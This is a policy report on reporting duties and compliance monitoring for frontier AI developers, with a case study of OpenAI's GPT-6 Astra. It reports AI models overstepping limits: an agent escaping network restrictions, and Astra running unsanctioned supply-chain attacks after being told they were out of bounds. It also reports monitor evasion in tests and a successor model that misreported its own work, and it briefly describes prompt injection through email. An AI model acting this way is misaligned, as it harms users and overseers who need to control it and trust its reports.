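# Reporting Requirements and Compliance Monitoring for Frontier AI Developers

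## Why regulators want to see into frontier AI development

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Reporting requirements legally oblige them to tell a government, and sometimes the public, what they are building, what their models can do, how they handle the risks and what has gone wrong. Compliance monitoring means continually checking whether they do what a law, a technical standard or their own published safety rules require.

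The harms lawmakers have in mind are rare and very large. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of California's frontier AI statute, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

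### One model, from plan to release

A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, designed for general use and adaptable to many different tasks. The same model may draft letters, write software and answer questions about chemistry. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time, so the models that qualify keep changing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) listed OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 among its examples for March 2025, and newer models have since overtaken them all.

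A developer planning a new AI model chooses the data, the learning algorithm and the amount of training compute, which is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training. Lawmakers have focused on compute because a company can estimate it in advance. Under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training takes more than 10^26 operations. A machine doing a billion billion operations per second would need just over three years to reach that threshold, so developers spread the work over many chips.

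The training run is the computing process that turns the data into a model. A language model usually starts by learning to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a long stream of text, and the run adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors. Weights are the numerical parameters that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Once training ends, they are for practical purposes the model, so anyone who copies them and has enough hardware can run it. A run can last several months, and developers commonly save a copy partway through, called a checkpoint, to assess progress. They then train the model further, for example by fine-tuning it on more specialised data and by reinforcement learning, in which they reward the kinds of answer they want. SB 53 also counts the compute used in these later stages.

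During and after training, the developer runs capability evaluations, which test what the model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen. These evaluations are less exact than the name suggests because testers have to draw out a model's abilities, and Bommasani and colleagues described the techniques of 2025 as nascent and ad hoc.

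The company's staff then use the model internally, for programming or research for instance, sometimes long before the public gets it. Outsiders rarely see this stage, and SB 53 does not treat it as deployment, which it defines as making a model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The public release may be a chatbot, an API (a connection through which other companies' software sends requests to the model) or downloadable weights. The model can keep changing after release as developers update it and customers fine-tune it and connect it to tools.

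### The argument of 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with 24 authors, set out the case for giving governments a regular view into frontier AI development. Four of the authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one the research arm of Cohere. They knew first-hand how models are developed, but their employers had a stake in what any rules would say. The paper warned that regulation can increase the power of incumbents, and noted that being listed as an author did not mean agreeing with every claim in it.

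Their case rests on three problems, the first of which they call the unexpected capabilities problem. As developers add compute and data, a model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly, but particular skills can appear suddenly. The paper's examples include modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are. The argument can hold without them, though, because a foundation model has so many possible uses that nobody can test them all, and some abilities only turn up after release. Users discovered that asking a model to reason step by step made it better at solving problems, without any retraining. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

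The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably prevent a released model from causing harm, even when they know what it can do. Users look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. An attacker can hide instructions in an email so that an AI assistant reading it sends the user's private data to a stranger. Much harmful use also looks like ordinary use to the developer, because writing propaganda takes the same skill as writing a company newsletter.

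The third difficulty, the proliferation problem, arises because models cost far more to create than to use. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create, so many more people could misuse a frontier model than could build one. Developers can also lose control of a model quickly. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Rivals can also reproduce a model, and thieves can steal one. If thieves take the weights before release, a regulator who inspects only released products will be too late.

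The three problems make each other worse. A developer may release or lose a model without knowing what it can do, and then be unable to get it back. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulation has to cover a model's whole life, including its development, and not only its eventual use in hospitals, banks or power grids.

In 2023 they did not think that any deployed model yet had capabilities of the severity they feared. Bommasani and colleagues have since reported that Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and that OpenAI described its models as close to being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, adds that models later found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and broke into outside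 databases. None of this was a catastrophe, but the case for oversight no longer rests only on forecasts.

The regime that the 2023 paper proposed has three building blocks:

- Safety standards, which say what a careful developer does, such as assessing risks before deployment and letting outside experts test the model.
- Regulatory visibility, meaning a regulator's ability to know what developers are building, what it can do and how they handle its risks.
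- Mechanisms for compliance, running from voluntary certification to penalties and, for the highest-risk activities only, licences.

Each block depends on the others. A standard changes little if companies ignore it, and an authority cannot punish a breach it never hears about. The paper argued that governments could start on standards and visibility immediately and hold back the tougher tools until the risks warranted them.

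Four routes could give regulators visibility into frontier AI development, and they differ in who decides what the regulator learns. Under voluntary disclosure, the government provides a framework and the company chooses what to put in it. Under mandatory reporting, the law specifies what the company must report, as American securities law does for annual and quarterly financial reports, but the company still writes the reports. In an audit, the regulator or a third party examines the company against an established safety and risk-management framework. Whistleblower protection covers people who take safety-critical information to the authorities, and it matters most where the company's own reports are false or incomplete.

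All four create a risk of their own, because an agency that stores sensitive details about frontier models becomes a target for spies and thieves. Anderljung and colleagues advised regulators to collect only what they clearly need, limit how long they keep it, and let few staff see it.

### What the developer knows and the regulator does not

A developer knows how much compute a training run used, what data went into it, which dangerous-capability tests the model did badly on, and how its engineers are already using the model. A regulator without legal powers has to rely on what the company chooses to publish. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Bommasani and colleagues scored 14 major developers on public disclosure. The average scores were 47% for risks, 31% for measures to reduce them, 32% for the sources of training data, and 15% for the model's effects once in use. The scores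 draw on reports the developers submitted and measure only public disclosure, so a government could in principle know more. In 2023, at least, Anderljung and colleagues found that regulators had limited visibility into frontier AI development, and that it came mostly from nongovernmental groups.

A regulator that misunderstands the technology may target the wrong companies or write rules that have no effect or cause unintended harm. It may also come to depend on AI companies to explain their own industry, which is one way regulatory capture (an agency serving the firms it oversees) begins.

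Anderljung and colleagues judged self-regulation insufficient for frontier models, though they credited voluntary standards with setting a baseline, building expertise and often becoming the foundation of later law. The paper's passage on self-regulation mostly asserts that it is insufficient, which is rather thin support for so central a claim. The underlying reason is that innovation can harm people outside the company, who have no say in the decision to release, and a voluntary scheme has no penalty for companies that ignore it.

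Later sources fill in some of what was missing. Bommasani and colleagues noted that competitive pressure may discourage companies from joining safety schemes or being open about their results. In its findings for SB 53, the California legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but concluded that not all developers' reporting was consistent and sufficient. This complaint is more modest than the one in the 2023 paper, and more convincing. The least careful company can decline to join a voluntary scheme, and outsiders cannot easily compare the companies that do join. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, announced its reporting duties in the press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, which presented them as turning existing voluntary commitments into law and creating a level playing field.

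The 2023 paper also lists risks of its own proposal. Compliance costs could slow useful innovation, governments could abuse their new power, and developers could move to countries with lighter rules. Licensing in particular might concentrate the industry among license holders. These concerns are weakest for reporting, because a company that has filed its report can still train and release its model, but this also means that reporting alone does not prevent harm.

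### Trust but verify

California's version of the argument began in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. He asked three academic and policy leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to help the state find a workable approach. The resulting report by Bommasani and colleagues, published in June 2025, set out principles under the motto "trust but verify" but didn't endorse any particular bill.

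The motto is a response to the "evidence dilemma", a term the report takes from an international panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. AI changes so fast that lawmakers must often act before they have much evidence. If they act early, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary, and Ziosi adds that ineffective policies may become entrenched. If they wait, a sudden leap in capabilities could catch society unprepared, and it may then be too late to respond.

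Bommasani and colleagues used the early internet to illustrate the danger of waiting. Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another, and researchers were warning about security by the 1970s. In 1988 the Morris worm, a graduate student's runaway program, compromised 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. Policymakers dealt with the incident but not the underlying weaknesses, which were very hard to remove by the time the network had become commercial.

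Trust but verify is meant to escape the dilemma by making the first rules produce evidence. Developers, who have most of the technical knowledge, design their own safety practices and disclose their reasons for them. Auditors, outside researchers, whistleblowers and government bodies then check the claims. If a legislature asks the wrong question on a reporting form, it can change the form the next year, with much less harm done than if it had ordered a whole industry to adopt the wrong engineering method. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, likewise treats mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

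To explain why developers' claims need verification, Bommasani and colleagues point to the tobacco and oil industries. Cigarette companies had confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, but from 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, according to the report, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. The report does not attribute the same motives to AI companies, many of which have themselves called for transparency. But AI companies, like those in tobacco and oil, know more about their products' dangers than anyone else and profit from selling them.

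The comparison with tobacco may understate the difficulty. Independent doctors could study smokers and count cases of lung cancer without the manufacturers' help, but nobody outside an AI company can test an unreleased model unless the company gives them access.

The approach also depends on governments acting on the evidence they receive. California already seems inclined to go further than disclosure. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reported that on 18 November the state recommended legislation with safety and security standards and ongoing oversight requirements for developers.

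### The main regimes

The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on the subject, as CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* noted in November 2026, so American law on frontier models is for now mostly state law. Tam, in *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new requirements, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) supply the state dates below. In order of taking effect, the regimes are:

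- **October 2023:** President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.
- **August 2024:** the European Union's AI Act, whose duties apply in stages.
- **January 2026:** California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.
- **January 2027:** New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act).
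- **January 2027:** Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, with its safety-framework and audit duties following in January 2028.

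## How a report could stop an unsafe system in time

A report prevents harm directly only if somebody reads it and then changes what happens to the model. Suppose a company is about to release a model that would give attackers real help in shutting down a power grid, and the law obliges the company to report to a state agency. For the agency to stop the release, five things have to hold in turn:

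1. The law covers this developer and this model.
2. The report contains the sign of danger.
3. Somebody who reads the report recognises the sign.
4. Enough time remains to act.
5. Somebody has both the power and the will to act.

### The chain in numbers

The chance that the whole chain holds is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(stopped) = P(covered) × P(sign | covered) × P(recognised | covered, sign) × P(time | covered, sign, recognised) × P(action | all four)

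The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor is the chance that one link holds when all the earlier ones have held. If the values were, purely for illustration, 0.9 for coverage, 0.8 for the sign, 0.7 for recognition, 0.6 for time and 0.5 for action, their product would be about 0.15. The chain would then fail about 85% of the time, even though each link is at least as likely to hold as to fail.

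Raising the chance of action from 0.5 to 1 doubles the result to about 0.30, while perfect coverage raises it only to about 0.17. Perfecting any link divides the result by that link's current value, so perfecting the weakest link helps most. A legislature that focuses on closing small gaps in coverage may gain very little.

The arithmetic holds only if each factor is conditional on the earlier ones, and a reform rarely changes only one of them. A legal power to pause a release creates time as well as authority. Raising both of those factors to 0.9 would give about 0.41. But developers who fear that power might write vaguer reports. If action became certain while the chance that a report contains the sign fell by half, to 0.4, the result would be 0.15, the same as without the reform.

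The model also leaves out the possibility of more than one report on the same system. Three independent reports, each with a 0.15 chance of stopping the system, would together have a chance of about 0.39, but they would not be independent if the same few officials read all three. The model also includes no penalty for false alarms, so an agency that halted every release would look excellent. Finally, it assumes a release is either stopped or allowed, whereas Anderljung and colleagues expected that in many cases the developer should release the system with extra safeguards.

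Some of these links depend on who receives the report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists four things a government recipient needs: information security, technical competence, governance capacity (which includes legal authority) and independence. Competence helps the recipient recognize an unsafe system, and governance capacity and independence help it act. The list doesn't include how fast the recipient can act, although the paper does call for timely information.

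### Prevention without an order to stop

Reports can also reduce harm indirectly, without an official intervening in a particular release. They can do this in three ways, which depend on different readers and work at different speeds.

Developers may take more care even before anyone reads their reports, because they know that others will see the results. Kolt and colleagues argue that a duty to report safety evaluations could deter companies from speeding up development at the expense of safety. But a company that must report whatever it finds has a reason not to look very hard, unless the law also requires it to run the tests. Kolt and colleagues also propose sharing developers' information on risks and safeguards only with those that contribute their own. A company could then fix a weakness that a rival had discovered.

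Regulators may learn from reports how to write better rules. Kolt and colleagues cite early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which did not address foundation models at all, as an example of what happens when regulators don't learn enough. California's SB 53 should supply evidence for later rules. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues list some of the choices the state must make in implementing the law, including how much detail a developer's safety framework should contain and how officials should triage incident reports. This learning can improve how regulators treat later models, but it does little about the model in the report.

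Third, a report could prompt outsiders to act. A customer can refuse to buy, an insurer can raise its premium, an investor can press the board, and a court can compare what a company knew with what it did. All of them need access to the relevant information. Kolt and colleagues propose giving details of development only to government, and sharing information on risks and safeguards with other developers and independent experts as well. That would help an agency decide whether to intervene, but an insurer outside those groups would learn nothing.

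### What is known and what can be undone

The evidence about a model improves as it moves from plan to release, and the options for dealing with it get worse.

Before training, a regulator could know the planned compute, data, training objectives and techniques, all of which Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report. Nobody can know at this point what the model will be able to do, so an order to cancel the run would have to be justified by a forecast, which is difficult. Everything is still reversible, however. Cancelling wastes money and preparation, but there are no weights to steal. Anderljung and colleagues suggested assessing risks before training and avoiding large jumps in capability between generations, but acknowledged that these practices were at an early stage.

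During training, developers can test checkpoints, pause the run or delete the weights. A model can do harm at this stage even though it has no users, because reinforcement learning now often lets it act through software tools. Pausing the run prevents further harm but can't undo what the model has already done. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that an agent in a later training run got through a gap in the company's network restrictions, and that OpenAI stopped the run.

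Internal use is the next threshold. The company can test the complete model before its staff rely on it, and can quickly cut off their access if something goes wrong, though code the model has already written may remain in the company's systems. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI required the model to pass alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model keeps to its instructions and restrictions) before internal use, and then restricted access for a period. OpenAI did this because its own framework required safeguards for internal deployment of models with Astra's level of cyber capability.

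Before release, the developer has far more evidence from capability evaluations, outside testers and attacks on the model's safeguards. It can still keep the model from the public, but by then it has paid for development and may have told customers when to expect the product.

Releasing a model adds evidence from real use, but by then users can do harm. The developer can ban accounts, tighten refusals or withdraw the model if it runs on the developer's own servers, but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Monitoring has limits even on the developer's servers. OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before Astra's monitor intervenes, because the monitor runs alongside the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors in tests that instructed it to.

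The US government may already have reversed a release, at least for models that the developer still hosted. A personal blog, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), says that the government had Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models pulled in June 2026, and that access returned in July with the government involved. The blog is a weak source for so large a claim.

### Twenty-seven days with GPT-6 Astra

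OpenAI's documents allow a fairly close test of the chain on a real model. The top level in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, is called Critical. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal.

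- **7 August 2026:** OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It paused internal Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements and promised to work with government agencies on testing.
- **28 August:** OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra, which it had been holding back.
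- **1 September:** OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as the company's first Critical model and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.
- **3 September:** Rollout began. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post, said that a limited set of organisations would get the model that day and ChatGPT's paying subscribers over the coming days.

A regulator told on 7 August would have had 27 days before the rollout, rather than the two days left if it had waited for the firm finding. The early steps had gone about as well as anyone could hope, because OpenAI's staff had found the sign of danger and the company had published it within a day.

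Twenty-seven days was probably enough for an agency with competent staff and access to the model to confirm the capability. In OpenAI's own expert-led tests, Astra produced its first working attack on a browser after 29 hours. That version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break the official release. It took less than 12 hours to produce an attack on a hardened operating system. An agency could repeat such tests in a week or two.

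Interpreting the results would have been harder. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that exposure to old flaws had inflated the score. In one task, the model failed with the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that. On new flaws from June to August, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. An official with only these documents could have argued for or against the Critical label, and OpenAI chose the cautious interpretation.

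The safeguards would have been harder for any outsider to check, because OpenAI was still strengthening them during those weeks. One part of its automated search for jailbreaks used about 200,000 GPU-hours just to run the model under attack, equivalent to roughly 310 Nvidia A100 chips running day and night for all 27 days. An agency would also need a near-final version early enough to attack it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complained that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had been unable to verify the final safeguards on an earlier OpenAI model. With Astra, a confidential Safeguards Report informed the leadership's decision to release. The public got a summary on launch day, so a regulator that relied on published documents would have had no time to act before the release.

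AISI did test Astra before its release. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that AISI's director confirmed this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reported that Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target depends on, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, Astra continued even after an explicit instruction that anything not listed was out of bounds. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and cautioned that awareness of being in a simulation might have influenced the model.

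Astra did better in OpenAI's own tests. The company had planted tempting targets outside the assigned task, and it reported that Astra never tried to reach them. The set-ups differed, so the two results do not contradict each other, but a regulator that saw only OpenAI's figure would have thought Astra better behaved than its predecessor in the very respect that worried AISI. OpenAI's system card, published on 3 September, did include sections on AISI's evaluations. Six days later, after the rollout had begun, the company added a useful caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

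A regulator that had put all of this together by late August could have asked OpenAI to wait, pressed for a narrower first release, or warned the operators of critical systems. It could also have asked why training of Astra's successors was about to resume. But in the United States, government testing depended on developers' agreement. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May 2026 that all five major American developers had joined voluntary pre-release evaluations by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which lacked permanent legal standing. AISI's access was no more secure. ITPro reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its Mythos 5.1 model and, citing Politico, that the White House had asked both companies to keep their next models from the institute until American authorities had tested them.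 If OpenAI had refused to wait, a regulator would have needed a separate legal power to halt the release.

None of this proves that releasing Astra was a mistake. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version completed 2.4% of requests to create proof-of-concept attacks, compared with 92% for the version reserved for vetted defenders. Restricting access in this way is the intermediate option that Anderljung and colleagues had in mind. Judging by the timeline, an outsider could probably have done enough before the rollout to question the company's judgement, but not enough to replace it.

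### The model OpenAI stopped itself

On 28 September, less than four weeks after it began rolling out Astra, OpenAI said it had shelved the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the company had planned to release it in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. In internal tests, the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It did not always accurately disclose what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

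Digital Trends reported that the new model had also improved at avoiding "model laziness", where a model stops before finishing a task. Customers want an agent to keep working until a task is done, but also to stay within the limits they have set. Jain described balancing the two as difficult.

Inside a company, most of the chain from report to action is short. OpenAI's staff had the model and tested it before launch, and the leadership could cancel the launch without asking anyone. The only doubt was whether they would. None of these news reports mentions a regulator's order. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* called the cancellation a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

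Outsiders learned the verdict but little about how OpenAI reached it. The Free Press Journal noted that the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the original report did not identify. Without knowing which evaluations they were, nobody outside can judge how far the model fell short or whether the same standard would stop another one. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, covers a GPT-6.2 Astra, so the decision delayed the Astra line but did not end it. This case provides no evidence about what happens when a company wants to go ahead, which is when a regulator matters most.

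### If nobody can halt the release

If there is no chance that anyone will act on a report, it cannot stop an unsafe system, however good it is. This is the basis of an obvious objection to disclosure laws, that they prevent nothing without a power to halt unsafe systems.

The objection is nearly right about the direct route, but it overlooks persuasion. An agency can warn a developer or propose further tests, and a developer that is unsure of its own results may well listen. But if a company is determined to release its system, a report only gives a powerless agency advance notice.

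The objection fails as a claim about disclosure in general, because the indirect routes work without an order to stop. Suppose developers would otherwise release 100 dangerous models, and knowing that others will see their results makes them fix or abandon 20. The direct chain, with its 0.15 chance of success, then stops 12 of the remaining 80, for a total of 32. Without the power to halt releases, disclosure would still prevent 20.

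This reply depends entirely on the 20, and the evidence for that number is thin. Kolt and colleagues argue by analogy with aviation, healthcare and finance, and do not measure the effect in AI. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been shelved because companies take more care under scrutiny, but it is equally possible that the company did not want to sell customers an agent that misreports its own work. The 20 may also depend partly on the power to halt, because a developer has more reason to fix a problem early if someone could later block the release.

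The other weakness is timing. Better rules arrive in time only for a later model, an insurer may not reprice until the policy comes up for renewal, and a court usually hears the case after the damage. That may be good enough for dangers that recur and cause limited harm each time. But when a single release could kill thousands of people, only the extra care that developers take beforehand comes soon enough, and the company that most needs to be stopped is likely to take the least.

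## Which developers and training runs must report

Even a careless company has no duty to report unless the law covers it. Lawmakers therefore need a test of coverage that works before the model exists and is hard for the developer to dispute. The EU and the three American states with frontier AI laws all built their tests around training compute.

### Why lawmakers count operations

A developer can estimate compute before training because it must reserve the chips in advance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore call for developers to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run starts, and to monitor it afterwards in case it exceeds the threshold.

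Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold leaves out small companies and nearly all universities without a separate exemption. Developers can measure it from their own logs, which record how many chips ran and for how long, whereas honest testers can disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

Compute thresholds rely on a loose link between training compute and risk. So far, the models trained with the most compute have generally been the most capable, so new dangers have tended to appear in them first. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and uses it because it considers no other measure as suitable at present.

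### The estimate

For a language model, the standard estimate of training compute is:

C = 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of active parameters (the weights used to process each token), and D is the number of training tokens.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter and token. When the model makes a prediction, it multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how to reduce the error. For each parameter, it calculates how the error depends on that parameter and, so that it can correct the earlier layers too, on the incoming number. Each of these two calculations takes a multiplication and an addition, which adds four operations.

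The word "active" matters because many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. The Commission's guidelines use the total number of parameters because they give the formula for dense models, where every token passes through every parameter. A token counts each time the model is trained on it. In one of the guidelines' examples, a model is trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, which counts as about 10 trillion tokens.

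Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 80 trillion training tokens:

C = 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

That is just under 10^26, the threshold in the state laws. If the developer then adds fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that use 10% as much compute as the original run, the total rises to 1.056 × 10^26 and exceeds the threshold. Adding 4.2% would also be enough to exceed it.

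*California SB 53* (2025) counts computing power used for training after the main run, along with "other material modifications", toward the reporting threshold. New York and Illinois do the same. Without that clause, a developer could end its main run at 9.6 × 10^25 operations and then do as much reinforcement learning as it liked without having to report. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to work through long tasks on their own, so excluding it would leave out some of the training that regulators most need to know about. Because the total keeps growing after release, the same model could launch outside the law and cross the threshold months later through routine updates.

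Under the guidelines, a developer can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. One of their examples uses an Nvidia H100, which peaks at 989 trillion operations a second, and assumes 50% utilisation. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take 25,000 chips just over three months. If each chip cost $2 an hour, a figure chosen only for illustration, the run would cost about $112 million.

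The two methods won't agree exactly. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes to be accurate within 30%. For the model in the example, the true figure could be anywhere from about 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26, so it could fall above or below the American threshold. SB 53's definition sets the threshold but doesn't prescribe how to count computation.

### Where the lines fall

| Regime and category | What brings a model or developer in |
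|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose AI model | More than 10^23 operations and able to generate language, or images or video from text (an indicative test) |
| EU, general-purpose AI model with systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission |
| EU, modified model | The modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute |
| California, New York and Illinois, frontier developer | Has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a foundation model |
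| The same states, large frontier developer | The same compute, plus more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates |

The EU's AI Act places heavier duties on developers of models "with systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold, and may argue in the same notice that the presumption is wrong. The developer bears the burden of proof and cannot rely on its safeguards, because the guidelines treat a hazardous model as hazardous even when its safeguards are good. The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

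According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

A company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* notes that if the company cannot find out or estimate the original's compute, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

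A company could use 3 × 10^25 operations to modify the model in the example, three times the EU's threshold for an entire new model, and still fall short of the one-third mark (3.2 × 10^25) that would make it responsible. If it did not know the original figure, about a ninth as many operations would make it responsible. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission says it will assess individual cases, but a rule that is more lenient toward those who modify bigger models seems backwards.

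According to a state Assembly analysis, California's vetoed SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and any model made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The laws that followed set no separate threshold for fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether they cover companies that build on open models. Opponents of the Illinois bill argued that smaller companies adapting such models could fall within the definition, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*.

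Most companies that build on other developers' models are probably not covered. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reads New York's law as excluding companies that only use, host or build applications on other people's models. SB 53 refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that only a company's own computing counts. But the total includes "the original training run", and the definition does not say who must have carried it out. A company that does heavy further training on an open model would be wise to get legal advice.

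The state laws require all frontier developers to publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but only large developers, as defined by revenue, need a safety framework and the risk assessments that go with it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the three states' threshold definitions as materially identical, so a developer that meets the thresholds in one state in effect meets them in all three. New York also requires some connection with the state and exempts qualifying academic research at its accredited colleges and universities, according to the National Law Review.

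### How many models qualify

In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts believed only a few models had crossed the state threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm's note on the newer Illinois law, still counts only a handful, and cites a forecast by unnamed analysts of about 30 models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Those figures are rough at best, but if they are right, the count will nearly double every year between 2027 and 2030. The number of companies should be smaller, because one developer may have several models over the threshold.

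The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and more models have already passed it. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected in April 2026 that tens of models would pass it in the coming months. The only firm number covers a wider group of companies, those that provide general-purpose models of any size. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in August 2026 the Commission's AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Some of these companies may have no model near the 10^25 threshold.

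The 10^25 presumption is supposed to identify the most advanced models, but tens of models cannot all be among the most advanced. The Commission can raise the threshold without asking the European Parliament for a new law. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on local companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision combined with a way to rebut the presumption. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing a report of an internal note, listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Two months later, Bertuzzi found that the Commission had still not committed to an update.

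California's process for updating its definitions is even slower. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can adopt them. Ziosi and her co-authors list which companies to cover among the design questions California still has to settle.

A more fundamental problem with updating the threshold is that no single number can both exclude ordinary models and cover dangerous ones. More ordinary models are passing the threshold, which is a reason to raise it, but developers are also learning to get dangerous abilities out of less compute, which is a reason to lower it.

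### Efficient training and distillation

Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations in 2026 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2029, and a company that first reached it then would be far below the state threshold. A separate Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper on state bills recounts that critics of SB 1047 made the same point, fearing that a fixed threshold would catch routine development while missing smaller models with worrying capabilities.

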